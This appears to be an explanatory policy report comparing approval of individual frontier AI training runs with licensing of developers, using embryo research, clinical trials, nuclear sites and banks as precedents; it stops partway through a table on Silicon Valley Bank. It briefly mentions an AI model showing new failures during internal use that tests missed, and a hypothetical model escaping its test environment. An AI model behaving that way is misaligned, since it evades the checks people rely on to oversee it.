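# Approving individual AI training runs or licensing the developers: how the two kinds of regulation compare

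## What is being authorised, and when

A government can control a dangerous activity after the event, with fines and lawsuits, or beforehand, by forbidding it until an official approves it. Prior control takes two main forms. Regulators of embryo research and clinical trials approve each project before it starts. Regulators of banks and nuclear plants license an organisation or a site and then supervise what happens there. Since 2023, researchers, lawyers and legislators have proposed both forms for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a handful of companies build at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

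### From training run to release

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output. A training run is a continuous process in which a developer adjusts those numbers using data or feedback. The first run, pre-training, is usually the largest, and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some developers rent the data centres that house the chips instead of owning them.

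All training after that first large run is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model's good outputs and penalises its bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training used to be a finishing step, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. A permission that covers only the first run therefore covers a shrinking share of what makes a model powerful.

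Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff start using the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. It may happen before public release or instead of it. Release gives outsiders access, either through a website or programming interface that the developer controls or through published weights that anyone can download and modify. After release the developer keeps updating the model, often by more fine-tuning, without repeating the pre-training.

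Lawmakers who want to catch important training runs early need a way to identify them before there is a model to test. They usually use a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the American Executive Order 14110, which a later administration rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26; *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives both figures. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. The operation count is a proxy for capability, and Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct. But governments can apply the proxy in advance, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment.

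### What the regulator can refuse

Statutes use the words "registration", "notification", "approval" and "licence" loosely. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) points out that the US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, defines "license" broadly enough to include approvals, registrations and charters. A better way to sort these duties is by what the regulator can refuse.

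The government can refuse very little under bare registration. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a registry in which developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data went into it, which tests they ran and what they know of its risks. The registry could punish incomplete or fraudulent entries, but the model would not have to meet any standard. However, the proposal would also penalise commercial buyers who fail to check that a model has a valid registration, so the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration.

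Under notification, the firm tells the regulator about a particular training run or release beforehand and need not wait for consent. Biber and Ruhl describe a stronger variant, the notice-of-intent system, in which the firm may go ahead unless the agency moves to halt it. They call this kind of activity "permitted until prohibited". Under approval, the project is unlawful until the agency consents, or "prohibited until permitted". The paperwork for the two could be nearly identical, but if an understaffed agency fails to answer, a firm that filed a notice of intent may proceed, while a firm that needs approval must wait.

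Licensing lets the regulator keep a firm out of a whole class of activity, and suspend or expel it later. While the firm holds a licence, it decides what to do within the licence's conditions.

Belfield outlines how requirements could grow over time. Companies would at first have to notify the government of planned frontier runs, and later would also have to submit a risk assessment. Eventually they might need approval for particular runs, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

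Project approval is the regulator's permission, given before work starts, for one described piece of work, such as a trial, a training run or a model release. The protocol is the applicant's written plan for that work, and an amendment is a change to the plan that the applicant must report or submit again. An entity licence permits an organisation to carry out a class of activities, subject to standing conditions and supervision. A facility licence ties the permission to a site, such as a laboratory, reactor or data centre.

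*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would not carry out certain work without a cryptographic licence. Such chips could enforce permission for a class of activity or for a single project. A developer that had passed an audit could hold a time-limited licence for very large training runs in general, and the authority could end it by declining to renew. Alternatively, the chips could require an authority's signature on each run.

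### Who, what and when

People debating AI licensing often conflate three questions: whom a rule covers, what the permission applies to, and when the firm must have it.

The trigger is the test that determines whom or what a regulation covers. A compute threshold applies that test to models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer to apply it to firms, and their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They reason that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and that some dangers, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff, are not properties of any model. Their argument is compatible with licensing developers but does not commit them to it. They deliberately leave open what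 the regulation would require, which could range from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants.

Permission can cover a firm, a site, a training run or a model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discuss licences for developing and for deploying frontier models, and note in a footnote that the government could license either the activity or the entity in both cases. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, applies licensing to the arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need a second licence to train a model in one of them and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also describes versions with fewer licences. One has a single licence at the outset, with conditions that last through training and deployment. Another requires a licence only at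 deployment, but makes it depend on how safely the developer trained the model.

Requiring permission before training protects against the earliest dangers, but the reviewer has the least evidence at that point. Anderljung and colleagues advise against relying on deployment licences alone, partly because a model can be stolen before release. Developers have since reported trouble during training itself. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to harden its research environments, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The next month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, which puts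 the check partway through development. Such a stage would be a hold point if a licensed firm needed the regulator's consent to go past it.

A check before internal deployment takes place once a model exists but when only the developer's staff are about to use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model that could work for long periods, and paused access. That is a reason to check models before internal use, but such a check may not be enough. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed the failures, and a government reviewer who relied on the same tests would presumably have missed them too.

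Requiring permission before release gives the reviewer a finished model and the most complete test results, but by then the model has existed, and may have been used inside the company, for months. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's own safeguards around a similar sequence, with separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

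A legislature can decide almost independently whom a law covers, what needs permission and when. A law could cover only firms that spend over $1 billion a year and still require approval of every model they release. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the opposite combination, in which training one model with 10^26 operations brings a developer under the law, which then applies to the developer's risky activities as a whole. A two-layer regime licenses the organisation or site and also requires approval of some individual projects.

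Bills before Congress differ in what they authorise and when, and their labels do not reliably show these differences. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act a licensing regime, but it requires consent to release a model, which makes it project approval. It would write into law roughly what the US administration was already doing with releases in 2026. The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill to ban superintelligence which, as Wilkins (2026) describes it in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, would issue credentials that laboratories need before they can work on advanced AI. Scholarly writing also groups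 different kinds of permission under one label. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers the American aviation, drug and nuclear regulators as three models of "approval regulation", though the drug regulator clears products and the nuclear regulator licenses sites.

### One firm under each regime

Imagine a company called Marlow. It spends $2 billion a year on AI research and owns one data centre, where it does one large training run, which takes four months and 3 × 10^26 operations. Its staff use the model for six weeks before Marlow releases it. Over the next year, the company releases five updates, all made by post-training. Four are small corrections to the model's behaviour. The other comes from a long stretch of reinforcement learning and makes the model far better at finding flaws in software.

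Marlow would meet either trigger, the billion dollars or the 10^26 operations. What it would then have to do depends on the regime.

| Event | Notification | Project approval | Entity licence | Facility licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the data centre | Nothing, unless the rule also covers sites | Nothing | Obtain a licence by showing sound security, risk procedures and management | Obtain a licence by showing that the site and its chips are secure |
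| The large run | Tell the regulator, then start | Submit a protocol and wait | Start when ready, within the licence conditions | Use the licensed site and record how the chips are used |
| Use by staff | Tell the regulator, if the rule covers this stage | Submit test results and wait, if the rule covers this stage | Follow the company's own risk procedures and keep a record | Nothing new |
| Public release | Tell the regulator | Submit test results and wait | Follow the risk procedures and disclose major new capabilities | Nothing new |
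| Each of the five updates | Tell the regulator | Report an amendment, or apply again and wait | Include it in a regular report, or report at once if the gain is large | Record chip use, if the work happens at the site |
| All year | Keep records | Show that the work follows the protocol | Admit inspectors and renew the licence | Admit inspectors to the site |

The number of decisions in the project-approval column can vary widely. If the law requires consent only before release and lets Marlow simply report its updates, the regulator makes one decision, but it makes six if every update needs fresh consent. Requiring consent before training, before internal deployment and before release raises the total for a single model to between three and eighteen. The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as a new run or a new model, which is hard to define. The entity licence needs one decision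 at the start, plus renewals, and moves the rest of the regulator's work into supervision.

The two regimes differ most over the powerful fourth or fifth update. On its own it might use far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold that counted each run separately would miss it, while a trigger based on Marlow's spending would still cover the company. But under an ordinary entity licence, Marlow's managers rather than the regulator would judge whether the update was safe to release, and the regulator would learn of it from a report.

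The facility licence is the narrowest of the permissions. It can protect the weights from theft during the run, but it does not cover what happens once Marlow copies them to other data centres to serve customers. If Marlow had rented its chips, the company renting them out would hold the licence.

A regulator that rejects Marlow's protocol stops one run without affecting the company's other products, whereas one that withdraws Marlow's entity licence shuts down everything the licence covers.

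### Four tests

Inspection load is the amount of checking a regime needs to be effective. In 2024, Belfield expected that only a few companies would be capable of frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, which would make project approval a small job. Marlow's five updates show how fast that job can grow, but an entity licence also creates an inspection load because it requires permanent supervision.

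Reviewers need enough knowledge to judge an application, but Smith notes that expertise in machine learning is mostly in industry and universities, and that the federal government lacks it. A reviewer approving a training run has to forecast what the model will be able to do, while one licensing a firm has to decide whether its managers and procedures deserve trust.

Whether approvals can keep pace depends on how long each decision takes compared with the time between changes. Suppose each decision takes three months and Marlow must wait for one before applying for the next. Its five updates for the year, including corrections, would then take at least fifteen months.

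Evasion is how easily a firm can escape the rule or hide a breach of it. Marlow might describe a new model as an update, train in secret, or divide its spending among sister companies so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle divided spending with existing tools, such as banking law's tests for common control. They also think an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier. A secret training run is harder to find from company accounts, so Belfield looks to the data centres, where auditors could check usage reports and eventually inspect the chips.

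## How regulators approve embryo research and clinical trials project by project

Britain has licensed embryo research one project at a time since 1991, and the United States has reviewed drug trials before they start since the 1960s. In both systems, the applicant commits to a written plan, and officials can block the work before it begins. The systems differ in who reviews the plan and in what happens if the regulator does not respond.

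### A licence for one embryo project

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates fertility treatment and embryo research in the United Kingdom. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, a research licence covers one project, at named premises, under one named supervisor, for at most three years. The HFEA may grant a licence only if the project needs to use embryos and is "necessary or desirable" for a purpose the law allows. The Act lists eight main purposes, including developing treatments for serious disease, promoting advances in infertility treatment and increasing knowledge about how embryos develop. Regulations widened the list in 2001 to include stem cell therapies and serious disease, according to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. Almost any embryology adds to knowledge of how embryos develop, so showing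 that the project needs embryos is presumably the harder requirement to meet.

The HFEA must also be satisfied that the supervisor has the right qualifications and character and that the premises are suitable, so even the purest example of project approval in British science involves some judgement of people and places.

An applicant first needs approval from a research ethics committee, a panel of experts and lay members that protects research participants. Imperial College London, in *HFEA License Applications* (2024), tells its researchers to get this approval before they apply to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) for a licence. The HFEA's *General Directions 0008* (2024) require the application to include proof of ethics approval, a floor plan, everything the embryo donors will read, the consent forms they will sign and a self-assessment. The HFEA charges £500, or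 £750 for projects that derive stem cells or transfer cell nuclei, according to its *Licence fees* (2022).

Outside scientists then review the proposal, HFEA inspectors visit, and the Licence Committee decides. According to the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026), a set of board papers, the committee has seven members, all from the HFEA's board, and meets six times a year. Nine of the fourteen board members at the January 2026 meeting were lay people, so the committee depends on its reviewers and inspectors for much of the science. The HFEA aims to finish the whole process within 80 working days. It met this target for every licence it awarded in January 2026, but for only 60% of licences in its worst month of the preceding year.

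A 2016 case shows how specific the permission can be. Kathy Niakan's laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London applied to renew the licence for an existing project and to add gene editing to it. The HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016) list an inspection report, a peer review and the supervisor's reply to the reviewer among the papers. The committee agreed, but the HFEA announced a hold point within the approved project, under which gene editing could not begin until an ethics committee had approved it. BioNews' *HFEA grants permission to genetically edit human embryos* reports that the team could study each embryo for 14 days and then had to discard it.

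The HFEA continues to supervise a project after licensing it. Its *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022) allow its staff to enter the premises at any reasonable time, examine equipment and records, and watch the work. Inspectors must visit at least every two years and may come unannounced, according to the HFEA's *How we regulate*. A researcher who wants to change the purpose of the work must apply again, with new ethics approval. In January 2026 the Licence Committee adjourned one request to change a project's activities because it wanted more information. Renewal requires another inspection and up-to-date ethics approval. A project closes when its licence runs out or the holder gives it up, as one holder did in 2025.

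This approval process covers very few projects. At the end of 2025, 25 research licences were in force across 23 centres, each for the full three years. The HFEA handled one new research application and four renewals that year.

### Clinics, and the treatment that needs two permissions

Fertility clinics get a different kind of licence, an entity licence tied to particular premises, which accounts for most of the HFEA's licensing. A new clinic submits an organisation chart, evidence of staff training, a quality management system and a programme of audits. Its first licence normally lasts two years and later ones usually four. While licensed, the clinic can carry out IVF without asking the HFEA about each patient.

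The HFEA's only regulatory sanctions are to refuse, suspend or revoke a licence or attach conditions to it. It suspended one clinic for five months in 2024 and none in 2025. For lesser problems it relies on shorter licences and more frequent inspections. Ten centres held shortened licences at the end of 2025 because of compliance concerns. The HFEA has proposed replacing renewals with ongoing licences and risk-based inspection. The Progress Educational Trust (2023), a fertility and genetics charity, welcomed the idea but warned that clinics which had criticised or sued the regulator might see extra inspections as persecution. It wanted the HFEA to show how it reaches each inspection decision.

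The HFEA combines the two regimes for mitochondrial donation by licensing the clinic and separately approving treatment for each patient. The treatment helps women avoid passing on disease through their mitochondria, small structures that supply cells with energy and carry their own DNA. Embryologists move the parents' nuclear DNA into an egg or embryo with a donor's healthy mitochondria.

A clinic must have its licence varied before it can offer mitochondrial donation. Under the General Directions, the embryologist must show that more than 70% of embryos survive the procedure and that they develop at least half as well as untreated ones by day five. The embryologist must also show that, on average, no more than 2% of the mother's mitochondrial DNA carries over. The permission names the embryologist, so in March 2026 the clinic in Newcastle went back to the Licence Committee to add another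 practitioner.

The clinic then applies to the Statutory Approvals Committee for each patient and explains why testing embryos for the disease would not be enough. Under the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), at least three members must attend, none may abstain, and a simple majority decides. A legal adviser and a specialist usually attend too. By July 2025, according to the HFEA, the committee had approved 35 patients, and eight babies had been born. Britain's animal research law also combines licences for establishments with approval of projects.

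The HFEA therefore offers a model of project approval only for embryo research and, in part, for mitochondrial donation. By contrast, the committee approves embryo testing for each disease once, and clinics licensed for such testing can then rely on that approval. By the end of 2025 the list of approved conditions had grown to 2,001, and 66 centres had the necessary licence. An AI regulator could similarly approve a type of training method once for all licensed developers, if it could describe the type precisely enough.

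### Thirty days in the United States

Before starting a drug trial in the United States, the sponsor, which is the company or institution responsible for the trial, sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. It contains animal results, details of how the drug is made, any earlier human data and a protocol. Federal regulations allow the trial to begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Because the sponsor doesn't have to wait for explicit approval, the application is closer to what Biber and Ruhl call a notice of intent.

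The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold. It can do so for a first trial in humans if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators lack the right qualifications, or if the file contains too little information to judge the risk. The last ground means the FDA need not prove that a drug is dangerous. It can also put a later trial on hold if the design cannot answer the trial's research question. It can impose a hold on a trial that is already running.

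Changes to a trial go through faster than the original application. The sponsor must file an amendment if a new protocol or a revision would significantly affect safety, the scope of the trial or its scientific quality. It can make the change as soon as it has filed the amendment and an ethics committee has agreed, with no new 30-day wait. If participants are in immediate danger, it can act first and report afterwards. The FDA also lets makers of some medical software agree future changes with it in advance.

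The sponsor has 15 days to report a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. It also files annual reports until the application is withdrawn or the FDA ends it.

A trial can go ahead if the FDA does not respond, but it also needs explicit approval from an ethics committee, which American law calls an institutional review board. The board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. It weighs the trial's risks against its expected benefits, checks the consent process and reviews a continuing trial at least once a year.

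### Britain's new rules

Britain reformed its clinical trial rules on 28 April 2026. Under the combined review, the sponsor sends one application to both the medicines regulator (MHRA) and an ethics committee managed by the Health Research Authority (HRA), as described in the HRA's *Transforming the UK's clinical trial landscape*. According to HLC's *UK clinical trials*, the two reviewers have at most 30 days to decide, or 14 days for early trials in healthy volunteers.

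The reforms also created "notifiable trials" for lower-risk studies, which HLC puts at around 20% of the total. Sponsors of these trials notify the MHRA and do not need its full approval. *Biggest overhaul of UK clinical trials rules in 20 years comes into force* (Moran, 2026) describes an automatic 14-day assessment for these trials. Some modifications to existing trials can use a similar fast route. Sponsors of other new trials still need the MHRA's approval before starting.

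UK law now also covers how trials are run and reported. Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026) notes that compliance with good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials, is now mandatory. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, sponsors must also register their trials and publish a summary of the results. This makes it harder to hide a bad outcome.

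Faster decisions remove only part of the delay. AHCS's *New clinical trial reforms aim to speed up access to treatments* (2026) cites regulators' figures showing that average set-up time for studies using the combined review fell from 169 days to 122. If the reviewers took their full 30 days without pausing the clock, about three months of those 122 days would still be spent on other steps. A forecast of how much project approval would slow AI development should likewise include the time developers spend preparing files and answering questions.

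### Notification and approval in Australia

Australia has two routes for trials of unapproved medicines and devices. Under the notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews the trial and the sponsor notifies the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national regulator, which does not evaluate the trial data before the trial begins. Under the approval scheme, the TGA must examine the data before the trial can begin. Mallesons' *Navigating Australia's clinical trial landscape* explains that more novel, complex or uncertain products are more likely to need the approval route.

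Very few clinical trials in Australia use the approval scheme run by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) instead of its notification scheme. The TGA's *Performance Report 2024-25* (2026) counts 1,260 notifications of new trials in the year to June 2025. Policinska and Cecchele (2026), in *Clinical Trials and Good Clinical Practice*, report that the TGA approved two trials through the approval scheme last year. Notification also covers early-stage research. Phase 1 trials, which include the first tests in people, were the largest group, with 485 notifications.

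Notification forms give the regulator only limited information about a trial. Policinska and Cecchele, who work at the TGA, list common mistakes in the forms: missing doses, incomplete addresses, and start dates earlier than the date of the notification. The TGA has to look for more serious problems through inspections, and it does few of them. In 2025 it carried out 21, covering 31 notified trials and no approved ones. Inspectors rated five subjects per inspection and recorded major deficiencies in 17 of the 105 ratings, but no critical ones. The programme inspects trial sites but not the ethics committees, whose judgement the notification route depends on.

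Australia's scheme shows that a regulator can leave nearly all advance review to others if a network of competent local reviewers already exists. Frontier AI has no such network, so a notification scheme copied from Australia would lack the reviewers who do most of the checking. The Australian figures also don't establish that notification is as safe as approval, because none of them compares injuries under the two schemes and the riskiest products are supposed to go through approval.

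The TGA is now reviewing the approval scheme to simplify the process, make timeframes clearer and give better guidance on which route to use.

### Caseloads and refusals

Regulators that decide case by case seldom refuse. The figures below come from the HFEA's board papers and the TGA's performance report.

| Decision | Cases | Refusals or other outcomes |
|---|---:|---|
| HFEA: embryo testing, 2025 | 57 | About 2 not approved |
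| HFEA: special import or export of eggs, sperm or embryos, 2025 | 25 | 1 not approved |
| HFEA: mitochondrial donation, 2025 | 5 | All approved |
| TGA: unapproved medicine for a single patient, 2024–25 | 227,358 | None rejected; 1,940 cancelled or withdrawn |

American holds are more common. Lapteva and Pariser (2016), in *Investigational New Drug applications*, found that the FDA's drug centre put on hold about 9% of the new applications it received in 2013. A hold is often temporary, since the sponsor can fix the problem and proceed.

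A low refusal rate could mean that applicants prepare well, that reviewers resolve problems by asking for changes, or that nobody reads the files closely. The HFEA's record fits the first two explanations fairly well. Its Licence Committee adjourned two of the four items before it in January 2026, and adjournments do not count as refusals. The TGA's single-patient scheme is harder to defend as a careful check on each case. It received roughly 900 medicine applications every working day and rejected none all year. At that volume, individual approval is close to registration, though the scheme may still deter some doctors from applying.

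A specialist committee can fall behind with a much smaller caseload. The Statutory Approvals Committee considered 87 items in 2025, up from 70 the year before, largely because of a burst of embryo-testing applications in May. The committee still got through its agendas comfortably, but the increase helped push the average wait for an embryo-testing decision above the 60-working-day target in every month from August to January. The HFEA is considering passing simpler cases to another panel or recruiting more members.

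### How far ethics committees agree

If two panels reach different verdicts on the same protocol, approval depends partly on which panel reviews it. *Consistency in decision making by research ethics committees* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) examined 18 applications that three English committees had each reviewed independently. The committees agreed on 11 and disagreed on seven. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is zero when reviewers agree no more often than by chance and one when they always agree, was 0.29. The confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.73, because the sample was too small to distinguish fairly good agreement from almost none.

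In *Impact of institutional review board practice variation on observational health services research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) describe submitting one observational study to review boards at 43 American veterans' clinics. Thirty-one boards put it through full review and ten gave it a quicker one. One exempted it, though it did not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky. Seeking these approvals took the researchers about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. The results show how differently boards can apply the same rules, but they are little guide to how boards would divide over a dangerous trial, because this study was low-risk and involved no experimental drug.

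Committees also notice different problems. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) compared the minutes of British committees that had considered identical applications. In each of three exercises, on average between 23% and 35% of the issues a committee raised were among the main issues across all the committees. Some of this variation may be useful, since one committee may spot a problem that the others missed.

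A national AI regulator with only one panel would avoid open disagreement, but it would also have no second panel to compare against to discover that the first was unreliable. To check, it could send some applications to two groups of reviewers who do not confer, and publish how often they agree. But with only a handful of frontier developers, collecting a useful sample would take years.

### Would a training run fit?

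Clinical trials suit project-by-project approval because each has a fixed question and a written plan, and exposes people to the treatment gradually. Suppose Marlow, the imaginary company, had to file a protocol for its four-month training run, as a drug company does for a trial.

A late-stage trial might test whether a drug reduces deaths from heart failure over two years compared with the existing treatment. The investigators choose the outcome and the number of patients beforehand, so the reviewer can weigh a known benefit against known kinds of harm. Marlow's run has a technical objective, such as predicting text more accurately, but the regulator wants to know what the finished model will be able to do, and a general-purpose model has no natural list of outcomes to test. The regulator could supply some, such as whether the model can find serious flaws in widely used software. That would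 give the review some fixed questions, but it would miss any danger nobody had thought to ask about. The HFEA's purpose test would work even less well, because Marlow and every other developer could truthfully say that their models might help to treat serious disease.

The written plan is a better match, at least for pre-training. Marlow could specify its data, its security, the number of operations, a schedule of tests and the results that would make it stop. An inspector could then compare the logs with the plan. Post-training is harder to plan because each round depends on the results of the last. Trials change too, and the Australian figures work out at about 2.5 variations for every new trial notified, but Marlow might change course several times in a week. American-style amendments, which can take effect once an ethics board agrees, would work only if the board met almost continuously,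 and the HFEA's 80 working days would take up most of the four-month run. Marlow could instead write rules for changing course into its protocol, as some adaptive trials do.

The comparison is weakest on exposure. A phase 1 drug trial usually involves 20 to 80 people, phase 2 up to several hundred, and phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. If the drug proves harmful in phase 1, few people have taken it, and the results inform the decision about phase 2. This works because the drug stays the same as the number of people grows, whereas in AI training the product changes. Marlow can train a small model first, but it builds the large one because it expects abilities that the small one lacks. The small model's safety results are therefore weaker evidence about the large model than phase 1 results are about phase 2.

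Release can follow the trial pattern much more closely. Marlow could offer the finished model to a few staff, then to selected outside testers, then to the public, with a decision at each step. While Marlow controlled access, a regulator could order it to switch the model off, much as the FDA can stop a trial. Once Marlow published the weights, no order could recall them. A drug trial also exposes mainly people who have agreed to take part, whereas a model that was stolen or escaped its test environment could harm people who had never heard of the experiment.

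Another advantage of embryo research is that its legal time limit is easy to check. The law forbids keeping an embryo after 14 days or after the primitive streak (an early sign of the body's layout) appears, whichever comes first. The HFEA cannot relax the limit itself and has proposed that the law allow 28 days. The Progress Educational Trust supports the change and argues that the current limit discourages even projects that would approach it without passing it. The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes growing recognition that its legislation has not kept pace with science. A compute threshold is almost as easy to check as the 14-day limit, but better training methods let developers get more capable models from the same number of operations each year, whereas human embryos develop on much the same schedule as they did in 1990.

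## How regulators license and supervise nuclear sites and banks

Reactor operators and banks make too many decisions that affect safety each day for officials to approve them one at a time. Their regulators instead examine the organisation, attach conditions to its licence and check whether it meets them. Marlow, which would struggle to write a protocol for its post-training, might find this kind of licence easier to work under. Whether it would protect the public as well depends largely on what the regulator does after finding a fault.

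### The British nuclear site licence

Building or running a nuclear reactor in Great Britain requires a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The map in ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) shows 36 licensed sites held by 16 organisations. One of them, Nuclear Restoration Services, holds 14 of the sites, most of them closed power stations.

A UK nuclear site licence is a facility licence, since it covers one site, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) spends much of its assessment on whether the applicant has the people, money and management to run the site safely. The licensee must be the site's "controlling mind", which means it holds the authority over safety even if a parent company supplies funds and strategy. It must also work out what staff and skills it needs and keep those posts filled. Contractors can do much of the work, as long as the licensee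 employs people who can specify and supervise it and judge the result. The licensee's design authority, a team that understands how the plant should work, must approve every change to the design.

ONR may also ask a new applicant to spend a period "shadow working", acting as though it already held the licence. ONR can then see how well the applicant's procedures work in practice before deciding whether to grant it.

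ONR has no standard time for deciding an application. The company building the Hinkley Point C power station received its licence in November 2012, about 16 months after applying. Sizewell C's developer applied in 2020 and waited until May 2024, partly because it had not yet settled its shareholders' agreement or acquired the land. Applicants pay for ONR's time. If ONR turns an applicant down, the applicant has no statutory right of appeal, though it can ask for a review of the process or go to court. Parts of the system may soon change, because the government has committed to 47 recommendations for reform, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*.

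### Conditions, safety cases and hold points

The licence carries 36 standard conditions. Most require the licensee to make adequate arrangements for a particular subject, such as training, incidents or maintenance, and then follow them. So the company writes the detailed rules and ONR enforces them. The company must have eight sets of arrangements ready when it applies, including those for training, record-keeping and a nuclear safety committee that advises it. Arrangements for operating the plant are not needed until it is built. A few conditions give ONR direct powers. Under condition 31, for example, it can order the licensee to shut down an operation.

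A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough for a stated activity. Suppose a reactor relies on a pump to circulate cooling water. The safety case would list the ways the pump could fail, estimate how often each might happen, and show that a backup would start before the fuel overheated. If the argument holds only while the water stays below a certain temperature, that temperature becomes an operating limit. Inspectors can check the plant against this limit, and operators know to stop if the water reaches it.

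A company can receive its licence well before it has finished its safety case. ONR requires a report showing that the site is suitable, but not yet a safety report for construction. The licensee then meets a series of hold points, where it submits the relevant part of its safety case and waits for permission to continue. ONR typically sets these before the first structural concrete, before fuel arrives for commissioning, and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. The licence on its own therefore authorises rather little, and British nuclear regulation in practice combines licensing the company with approving each major step.

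Each site has a nominated safety inspector and a nominated security inspector, who carry out planned inspections and call on specialists. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors on organisational capability, refers them to a policy of setting their priorities by risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own staff at power plants since the late 1970s, traditionally at least two per site. These resident inspectors walk around the plant and sit in on meetings, so they see ordinary working days as well as the days the company has prepared for. The commission moves them on after a few years because they might grow too close to the people they inspect. A resident inspector at Marlow would learn little from walking around the data centre, and would need access to the company's training logs and internal messages.

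### How bank supervision works

Bank regulators approve fewer individual decisions than nuclear regulators and rely more on supervising the firm, but they still decide which firms can become banks. A new British bank applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, with a business plan, evidence of its funding and an explanation of how it will manage risk. By law, the authority has traditionally had six months to decide on a complete application and twelve months on an incomplete one, and in 2025 the government announced plans to shorten both periods. The authority can also authorise a bank that is still building its systems, with tight limits on the deposits it may take until they are finished.

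British regulators check senior managers' honesty, competence and financial soundness before they take up their posts. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so that after a failure the regulator can tell whose job it was to prevent it.

Capital rules limit how much of a bank's business it can fund with borrowed money. Capital is roughly what shareholders would have left if the bank paid all its debts, and losses reduce it before they reach depositors. Under the international Basel standards, a bank needs common equity of at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk, plus a further 2.5% as a buffer. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $7 billion. The regulator does not have to foresee which loans will go bad, because the same capital absorbs losses from any of them.

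The United States had about 4,700 insured banks and savings institutions in early 2023. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, supervises large ones through what it calls continuous monitoring. Supervisors meet managers, read internal risk reports every week, month or quarter, and examine particular subjects in depth. They also run the same examination at several banks and compare the results. An AI regulator could do this with even a handful of developers. Each bank gets confidential ratings, normally once a year.

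When bank supervisors find a problem, they first raise it privately. They send the bank a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent, and they may lower one of the bank's ratings. The next step is usually a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank's board promises specific fixes. After that, supervisors can issue formal orders, impose fines and remove managers. As a last resort, the authority that chartered the bank can close it, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can withdraw the bank's deposit insurance. It is much less clear that a government would withdraw a leading AI developer's licence.

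### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover fully, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California's bank regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

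The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems. The table uses "liquidity" to mean a bank's ability to pay depositors on demand.

| Date | What Federal Reserve supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong every year |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about how the bank managed liquidity |
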